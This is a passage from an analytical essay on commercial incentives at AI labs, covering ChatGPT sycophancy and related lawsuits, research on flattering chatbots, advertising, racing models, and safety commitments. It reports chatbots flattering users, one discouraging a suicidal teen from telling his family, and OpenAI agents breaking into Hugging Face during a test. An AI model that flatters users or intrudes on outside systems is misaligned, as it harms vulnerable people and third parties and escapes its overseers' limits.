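Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a teenager in California who began talking to the chatbot about suicide in March 2025 and took his life in April, two weeks before the release of HH. The chatbot suggested a crisis line several times but also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

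A list of cases cannot show how many of these people would have become ill anyway. Later in 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people out of 800 million. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Any group that large includes many people who are unwell, so these figures don't show how often the chatbot made someone worse either.

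A rate as low as 0.07% helps explain why an A/B test could miss the problem. In a test group of 10,000 users, that is seven people. If those seven became obsessed with the chatbot and used it all night, the test would count them among the most satisfied users.

In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and one minor, four of whom had died by suicide. The groups allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to an Associated Press story summarised by the Japanese incident tracker 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. A mother who sued in 2026 alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*).

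In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups behind the earlier suits, announced three more, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. He believes the conversations persuaded Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer.

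Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that month. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent assessments of the evidence.

Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say the chatbot drew up a schedule for their daughter to reduce her seizure medication. If that is true, the fault may have been bad medical advice rather than flattery or engagement. A chatbot could give such advice whether or not it was agreeable.

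| Claim | Who makes it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released the April update although some testers had doubts | OpenAI | Admitted |
| Users of HH were more likely to return daily | Four employees | Reported |
| OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings | Plaintiffs | Alleged |
| ChatGPT's design led to particular deaths | Families | Alleged |

If courts make OpenAI pay for such harm, the incentives will change. In the example above, a lab that expected to owe users $2,000 in damages for releasing Warm would earn more from Candid. But damages change the incentives only if victims can prove what caused the harm, which is difficult when someone was already struggling. As KQED put it on 1 December, the families are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

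### How far the corrections went

OpenAI made ChatGPT safer in August 2025 by replacing GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested both models with Stanford psychiatrists and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health issues. GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

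Some users disliked the change and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Altman announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that users could soon choose a friendlier personality. That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users before the end of the year.

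OpenAI's target for daily users needed another measure beside it to show whether people returned because ChatGPT was useful or because it flattered them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company watches whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. She is right that useful products bring people back, but after April 2025 OpenAI knew that flattery does too.

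OpenAI finally withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite protests from people who loved it. By then only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. The company deserves some credit for being willing to disappoint its most devoted customers, although there were so few of them that it had little to lose.

### Whether people want a flattering chatbot

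One company's mistake does not show that the market rewards sycophancy in general. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined the idea more broadly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

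Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. Some got a model that endorsed their behaviour and others got one that did not. The first group rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the second and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

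In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute, and the effects on their judgement were larger. When participants wrote letters to the other person, three-quarters of the non-sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of the flattered group. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not make it less persuasive.

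These results closely fit the story of Candid and Warm, but they may be weaker evidence than they seem. The comparison was with a model that disapproved of the user, which few people enjoy. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because participants often took neutral answers as approval. In the live experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

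Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral model by taking ordinary answers and stripping out any validation in a second step. In one study, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it liked it because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

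The same team followed 1,364 people for three weeks, during which those who had a chatbot held 12 conversations with it. People with the sycophantic model ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They did not spend less time with other people or feel worse overall, and in a further experiment, a single conversation did not make people blame others more. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as a plan to end a friendship, so the average effect of chatbot use may be even smaller.

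### Evidence that the market does not push for more

The best evidence against the pessimists comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave each of 1,500 people ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an ordinary AI model, some chatted with one told to be more sycophantic, and the rest didn't chat with anyone.

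The ordinary model was sycophantic, with about 62% of its arguments supporting the participant's leaning. Yet the gap between groups with opposite leanings, such as people who leaned towards sharing a lot and people who leaned towards sharing little, shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. The gap would have widened if people had simply followed the model, and 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that it would. On questions with a correct answer, people who used the model also did slightly better than people with no AI.

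Their explanation is that people expect some flattery and discount it, as shoppers do with a salesman's compliments. The facts and counterarguments are still useful. The effect was stronger among frequent AI users, which suggests that people may learn to discount flattery.

But more flattery canceled most of the benefit. When the model raised its share of supporting arguments to 77%, participants' choices were about as far apart as those of people without AI. Participants also found this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, so a company would have gained nothing by offering it.

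Conlon and Schwardmann then tested 102 other models from 17 companies, including ones released in 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance has shown no upward trend since 2024. That is evidence against the idea that the market drives companies to flatter users more each year. But the industry has also not become measurably less sycophantic since the GPT-4o affair, at least in advice on decisions like these.

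Two other studies from late 2026 suggest how to reconcile these results. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people were less satisfied with an "objective" chatbot than with an ordinary one (3.76 versus 4.41), but their ratings of openly sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary one. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that people trusted a neutral or mildly affirming chatbot more than a critical one, but trusted it less once it became sycophantic.

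People therefore seem to like a moderate amount of validation. A lab that gives them what they like will provide that amount and has no reason to make its chatbot praise every bad idea. This is much better than ever-increasing flattery, but it is still not the level that would serve users best, because they reward a model for making them feel understood even when its advice is no better. An average preference is also weak evidence about the small number of people for whom even moderate validation is dangerous.

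### Heavy use and loneliness

Engagement could also harm people by taking up their time, whatever the chatbot tells them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

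People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels on these measures. But participants chose how long to chat, so heavier use may not have caused these differences. Someone whose partner moves out in week two, for example, may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, without either change causing the other. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

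The comparison between voices is more reliable because the researchers assigned them at random. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.16 minutes of chat a day, and those who typed averaged 4.35. Yet for a given amount of use, the expressive-voice group was slightly less lonely and less dependent. A feature that makes people use a product more can therefore be harmless or even good for them, so a lab that banned every engaging feature would make its product needlessly worse.

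The trial still does not justify using engagement as a target, because the advantages of voice faded among the heaviest users, whom a company that measures success by hours of use would most want to keep.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising gives a lab a more direct reason to want long and frequent conversations. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in the US for adults on ChatGPT's free version and its cheapest subscription. It said labeled ads would appear below an answer when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation.

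OpenAI promised that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers or see users' conversations, and that it would not sell them users' data. It also promised to keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics, and said that it does not optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned as the test began in February and explained why in the New York Times. She did not object to all advertising and expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules, but she worried that ads would give the company strong incentives to break those rules later, as she thought Facebook had done. People have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, and she feared that advertising based on these conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands.

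OpenAI could keep its promise that ads won't influence answers and still build a worse product. Suppose it earns two cents for each reply with an ad beneath it, and a user asks how to fix a dripping tap. A version that solves the problem in one reply earns two cents, while one that first asks three unnecessary questions, each in a separate reply with an ad, earns eight.

The promise about time spent is therefore at least as important as the one about answers, and outsiders will find it harder to check. A researcher could look for biased answers by asking the same questions many times from accounts with and without ads, and comparing which brands the chatbot recommends. That comparison would not show whether OpenAI had made the chatbot more talkative for everyone. OpenAI could also keep the promise about time while pursuing a target like Turley's, since the number of daily users can rise without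 anyone spending longer in the app.

The best argument for ads is that they pay for free access. A cleaner who cannot afford a subscription may well prefer a chatbot with ads to a much weaker one without them. The ad revenue gives OpenAI a reason to keep serving her, but it means the company is also selling her attention to advertisers.

### Whether paying customers solve the problem

Subscriptions remove some of this pressure, though only for the minority of users who pay. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same revenue whether she has ten conversations or a thousand, and the thousand cost the lab far more in computing. The lab wants her to renew, so it has no financial reason to waste her time. But she may renew because the chatbot is useful or because it always takes her side, and the lab can't tell which from her payment.

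Business customers are often better judges of whether a model serves them well. A company that pays a lab to write software can check whether the software runs, and it gains nothing from flattery about its code. If most of a lab's revenue comes from such customers, the lab has a strong financial reason to make its models accurate.

Some businesses want the opposite, however. Replika, an AI companion app, was an early customer of OpenAI, and many of its users fell in love with their companions. OpenAI's staff argued over whether to allow this. The two companies later stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred its business customers from using its models for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to ChatGPT's users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

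Demand for accuracy does not always make a chatbot more honest about people's lives, because the same model often serves both businesses that need accuracy and people who want personal advice. OpenAI kept GG for its gains in maths, science and coding, the kind of improvements businesses pay for, but people who asked it for advice about their marriages also got its flattery.

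## When safety costs money: risks to people outside the sale

Customers who discover that a chatbot has misled them can cancel their subscriptions, but people who never bought anything from the lab can't put that pressure on it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of OpenAI's own tests. Hugging Face had no part in the test but had to deal with the intrusion. Under Heath's rules, a company should prevent such harm or pay for it, but profit alone may give a lab too little reason to do either.

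### Why a lab may spend too little

Suppose a safety measure costs $100 million and cuts the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. On average, it prevents $500 million in damage, five times its cost. But if the lab would bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, the measure saves it only $50 million on average. A lab that looked only at profit would decline the measure, which on average would leave it $50 million better off and everyone else $450 million worse off.

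A reputation for safety can reverse the decision if it attracts customers who bring in more than $50 million of extra profit. Stricter liability would also reverse it if the lab had to pay for more than a fifth of the damage, because the measure would then save the lab more than the $100 million it costs. So even a lab that cares only about profit can have a financial reason to be careful, provided that customers reward safety or the law makes the lab pay for enough of the harm.

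Reputation works poorly for rare disasters, though. If one lab has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and another has a 1% chance, both will probably have clean records, so customers can't tell which is safer. Customers can see a published safety report or a public refusal to sell, but not better locks on a data centre, even if the locks would prevent more harm. A lab that wants to be known for safety may therefore spend its money on whatever customers notice.

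Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a disaster did $10 trillion of damage, investors in a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its IPO, would bear at most 15% of it, and investors in a $5 billion start-up at most 0.05%. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that companies may give too little weight to disasters they could never pay for. In this respect, a very valuable lab has more reason to be careful than a less valuable one.

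Insurance could bring investors' interests closer to the public's, since an insurer would charge a careless lab more. But according to Nolan, Anthropic warns prospective shareholders that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Safety work also takes time, and the delay can cost more than the work itself. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion. If a new model would raise that by a tenth, each month of delay would cost the company about $570 million in revenue. Anthropic would also have to keep paying for compute during the delay. It has committed $895.4 billion to compute, and Ina Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, explains that the contracts run for years and include minimum payments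 even for capacity the company doesn't use. Many of its customers, however, pay by usage and can leave at any time. A lab that has signed such contracts to keep growing will find it harder to delay a release for safety work.

### A race in which caution loses

Delay is most expensive when a rival is close behind. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI. It works like this:

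1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

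Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so it gains the difference, se, each time the cut turns a loss into a win. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

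se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

In a model where n teams race to build AI, the teams choose total safety if µ, the largest possible gap in their capabilities, is at least en, where e measures the enmity between them. With two bitter rivals (n = 2, e = 1) and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level s of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability and when everyone knows everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

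| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding rivals increases the danger in every column, and lower enmity reduces it. However, when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. More surprisingly, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader needs only enough speed to discourage the runner-up, so its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity e. If e is 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3.

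That result partly supports the Anthropic founders' belief that a company must lead in technology to lead on safety, since a team with a long lead has time to take more precautions. But every lab can use the same argument to justify going faster, and if they all do, none of them will have a long lead.

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss shareholders, but e can be applied to them. Shares in a lab become worthless whether its AI causes a catastrophe or a rival takes the whole market, so someone who cared only about those shares would have an e of 1. Someone who also wants to survive should have a much lower e, because a rival's success is far better than a catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. If he acts on that belief, he will take more care than a manager who cares only about the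 share price.

Owning part of a rival also lowers e. Google holds Anthropic stock, so it would still gain something if Anthropic won. The same shareholding that may soften price competition could therefore make the race slightly safer.

The percentages in the table are not forecasts. Real labs release one AI system after another instead of competing in a single race, and some safety work makes a product better. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators.

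### When rivals can agree to be careful

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, included those missing forces in their analysis. They considered a race without an end, in which each lab tries to stay ahead. They assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they granted that latecomers sometimes do better by copying the pioneer's research. To study the worst case, they also treated labs as if they cared only about profit, though they didn't believe this was true.

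Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they don't usually compete by cutting safety. Askell and colleagues thought this was because regulators, courts and customers make them pay for most of their failures. They expected all of these pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, regulators would struggle to measure it, and the harm may fall on people who are hard to identify or not yet born.

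They described the labs' choice as a game. The figures below are invented, and show what one lab earns.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Lab cuts corners | $12 billion | $4 billion |

The lab earns $2 billion more by skimping on safety, whatever its rival does. If both labs skimp for this reason, each earns $4 billion instead of $10 billion.

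Now suppose that customers desert a lab that cuts corners alone, which lowers the $12 billion to $9 billion. Let p be the probability that the rival will be careful. Being careful pays on average if

10p + 2(1 − p) > 9p + 4(1 − p)

which is true when p is above two-thirds. A lab that trusts its rival will now be careful, and one that doesn't won't. If a careful lab with a careless rival could also earn $3 billion instead of $2 billion, p would need to be only above one half.

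Askell and colleagues call the first change "low advantage" and the second "low exposure". Cooperation also becomes more likely with "high trust" (a higher p), "shared upside" (more than $10 billion when both labs are careful) and "shared downside" (less than $4 billion when neither is). OpenAI's 2018 charter included an unusual attempt to create some of these conditions. If a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

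The game oversimplifies carefulness. Labs can be more or less careful, can cut corners unintentionally, and often can't see what their rivals are doing. But they also interact repeatedly, so each has a reason to build trust and avoid retaliation.

In other industries, promises between rivals seem to work better when somebody can enforce them. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear companies inspect one another's plants, with Responsible Care, a safety programme in the chemical industry. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can punish offenders.

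Price competition between two labs benefits their customers, but competing by cutting precautions harms outsiders and may harm the labs too.

### Promises that changed

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its most dangerous models need. The revision allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, check that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly.

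OpenAI's clause makes its own caution depend on its rivals'. This is a sensible strategy in many repeated games, because the threat of retaliation can keep both sides cooperating, but here the retaliation would also harm bystanders. If another lab drops its safeguards and OpenAI follows, the public faces two dangerous systems instead of one. The clause has no downside for OpenAI, and any commercial company would like to have such an option. Outsiders should at least learn if OpenAI uses it, if the company keeps its promise to announce the change.

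OpenAI's promise about computing power was much harder to check. In July 2023, it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team researching how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI broke up the team that month, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

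OpenAI had not published how much compute it owned or when the team would get its share, so outsiders had to rely on accounts from former staff. Sales probably made the pledge harder to keep. A chip that a safety researcher is using can't serve customers, so the pledge costs more in lost sales as ChatGPT becomes more popular. A purely commercial firm would have had the same reason to delay, and might never have made the pledge, although such a pledge also helps to recruit researchers.

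In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a list of uses it had said it would not pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Its stated reason was that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition. The change was public, but nobody outside Google knows how much business the company had lost because of the old list.

Anthropic's main promise was its Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2025), which tied the training and release of more capable models to stronger safeguards. The policy originally committed Anthropic to pause if its models became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that binding commitment in February 2026. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might become less safe.

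techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* sets this history beside the company's valuation. The commitment existed when Anthropic was worth $4 billion, survived at $183 billion and disappeared at $380 billion. The pattern fits the idea that a pause became too expensive, but it proves little. Anthropic's models became more capable over the same period and its rivals improved, so its stated reason would predict the same sequence.

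The stated reason is also respectable. In the game above, Anthropic was worried about earning $2 billion while its rival earned $12 billion, and about the rival's model being more dangerous. But every lab can make this argument, and if they all do, none of them pauses. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic takes the same position in its share filing. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will adopt the rest of its proposals for slowing frontier development only if the whole industry does.

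*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds no clear account of what evidence would lead Anthropic to stop scaling up its models, and suggests that fundraising and competition drive the company's decisions more than formal safety policies do. The argument about rivals doesn't answer the complaint about evidence, because a company could promise to pause only if others did and still say exactly which test results would make it ask them to.

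### Revenue refused or delayed

Labs have also turned money down. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow the US military every lawful use of its models, because those uses could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The company has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

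The Pentagon contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, or roughly one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. The possible loss of other business mattered more. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and expects that some customers may delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Outsiders can verify the government's actions but can't count the customers who quietly chose another supplier. Anthropic's sales kept growing quickly during the dispute, which shows that it could afford its position, but it may still have lost sales because of it.

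A purely commercial firm might well have accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown, though it said the agreement ruled out similar uses. Commercial firms sometimes refuse military work to keep their staff happy. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google announced that it would not renew a contract to analyse drone footage. But Anthropic held its position even after the government began to punish it, when a company that cared only about profit would have had strong reasons to settle. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic's plans to go public, treats the dispute as proof that the company will accept losses for its principles. The evidence supports that claim, at least for this principle and losses of this size.

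Anthropic's limits on Chinese-owned customers cost it money more predictably. In September 2025, it stopped selling to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms based in countries it doesn't serve, such as China. It said such companies could face legal pressure to share data or help Chinese military and intelligence services. Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars, a figure nobody outside the company can check.

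The policy also protects Anthropic's investors. A rival can train its own model on a huge number of Claude's answers, a practice known as distillation. Keeping potential rivals away from Claude makes this harder, so a purely commercial firm might have imposed the same limits, especially if it hoped to please the US government.

Anthropic's record of enforcing its rules is mixed. Ina Fried reports that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. That is several times the revenue it says it gave up by excluding Chinese-owned firms. Some outside experts think much of this was distillation. Anthropic may not have been able to identify these customers in time, but the figure shows how much revenue depends on how hard it looks for violations. If the share falls in later filings,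 investors will see the drop but won't know whether Anthropic caught the violators or changed what counts as a violation.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) describes how the company postponed training a new model while it strengthened its defences against theft. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement could bring shareholder lawsuits, so the claim is more credible than one in a blog post. But model theft harms investors as well as the public. A thief could use the model for cyberattacks or sell cheap access to it, and the risk of resale alone would make a commercial firm want good security. The public benefits only if the lab spends more on security than its own losses would justify, and we can't tell from a month's delay whether Anthropic did.

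It is also unclear how much money companies lose by restricting releases. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but says it held back partly to avoid starting a race. If so, it may have given up the most valuable head start in the industry. But the company was young and its product was unfinished, and nobody can know how many users an earlier release would have attracted.

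In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software, to selected organisations that would use it for defence. General release would have brought in more customers, if Anthropic had enough compute to serve them. But it would also have given criminals the same tool and exposed Anthropic to blame for their attacks, so a cautious commercial firm might have made the same choice. Government restrictions, such as the export controls that Anthropic tells investors could return, don't show whether a lab is willing to make sacrifices.

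OpenAI's main recent example is its delayed IPO. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the company filed confidentially in June 2026, but that Altman said on 11 September that going public now would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety". He wanted OpenAI to work first on safety and alignment, and on how labs and governments could cooperate. That same week, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over safety, setting off calls to slow AI development.

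Delaying its stock market listing could help OpenAI be careful, because the managers of a private company don't have to explain a delayed product to public shareholders every quarter. But a company with no interest in safety might also avoid selling shares in a week when people are talking about the end of the world. Although Altman delayed the listing, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for banks the day before his interview. He hasn't named a price at which OpenAI could have sold its shares, so outsiders can't work out what the delay cost.

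### Whether customers pay for safety

If safety attracted enough business, none of these decisions would be a sacrifice. People who claim that safety attracts enough business often fail to distinguish between two kinds of safety. A bank that buys an AI model wants it to keep client data private and follow instructions, and will pay more for this because the bank itself would suffer from failures. The bank has much less reason to pay for a model's refusal to help make a biological weapon, which protects people who are not the bank's customers or shareholders.

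Safety work that protects customers can also protect outsiders. A lab that understands its models well can probably make them both more reliable and less dangerous, and the same monitoring can catch a careless employee and a criminal. Revenue from customers can therefore fund some protection of outsiders, but it is less likely to fund a precaution that only slows the lab down, such as waiting two months for the results of a test of whether a model could help someone build weapons.

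Ina Fried reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year, and that half of the 500 largest US companies pay it $100,000 or more. So a lab with a reputation for caution can sell a great deal, but its customers may have chosen it for other reasons, since Claude is also very good at writing code.

Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 suggests that quality matters more to customers than safety. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to problems with Anthropic's models, several of which users disliked, at a time when OpenAI's new model impressed people. Anthropic hadn't become noticeably less careful during those three months, so customers who bought mainly for safety would have been less likely to leave. This explanation is, however, one analyst's reading of one quarter.

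Consumers did respond to the Pentagon dispute. Within days, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, overtaking ChatGPT, and some ChatGPT users announced that they were leaving. So a public stand can bring in business, at least for a while. But those customers were rewarding a refusal they had seen on the news, and people are unlikely to download an app because its maker delayed a training run to improve security.

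Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that safety has cost Anthropic much money. But Anthropic is still admitting that safety measures and revenue can conflict.

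SAN suggests that the stock market could settle the matter, because a premium price for Anthropic's shares would indicate that investors prefer safety to speed. But the shares may have risen after the IPO only because the company's sales were growing rapidly. A share price also can't show whether a lab is safe or only looks safe, because investors who expect to sell before a disaster would value both equally.

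Safety may be more profitable when labs compete for staff. A few hundred researchers have a large influence on how good a model is, and many of them worry about what they are building. Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, and left when he concluded that the industry was moving too fast. For a lab that depends on such people, a $100 million safety measure could easily be worth more than $50 million because it helps the lab hire and keep them. Employees can also see precautions that customers can't, which gives the lab a reason to choose ones that work. But these incentives last only as long as researchers care about safety and have somewhere better to go.

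### Lobbying and political money

A law that applied to every lab would change their incentives more reliably than pressure from customers or staff. Fines for neglecting safety would make neglect less profitable, and a careful lab would no longer have to trust its rivals to be careful too. A lab that wants to be careful but fears losing the race should therefore welcome such a law. A lab that opposes it may think the law is badly designed, or may prefer to keep the profits from neglecting safety.

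An early test came in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they didn't. In the earlier example, this would raise the share of the damage that the lab expects to bear. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic first asked for changes, including less power for the state to act before any harm had happened. After legislators made many of those changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

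A year later, California passed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the law, which cost it little because it already published a safety policy. The law also stops rivals from saving money by not disclosing this information.

AI companies and investors have funded both sides of the political fight over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state laws on AI, began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is less than three hours of the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Some political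 groups don't have to name their donors, so the public total for either side may be too low.

The donation probably cost Anthropic less than the political backlash to its positions will. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company tells investors its public positions have drawn criticism from influential political figures. The company says this could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visas, but it still expects to keep backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy. A purely commercial firm would be more likely to give to both parties and keep its views on catastrophic risk to itself.

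In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would hurt start-ups. Seeking such regulations would break Heath's rule against barriers to entry. But SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law gives Anthropic little protection from newcomers. Supporting a law that could stop Anthropic from training or selling its next model would put far more of its revenue at risk than supporting SB 53 did.

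## How investors' claims change an organisation with a public purpose

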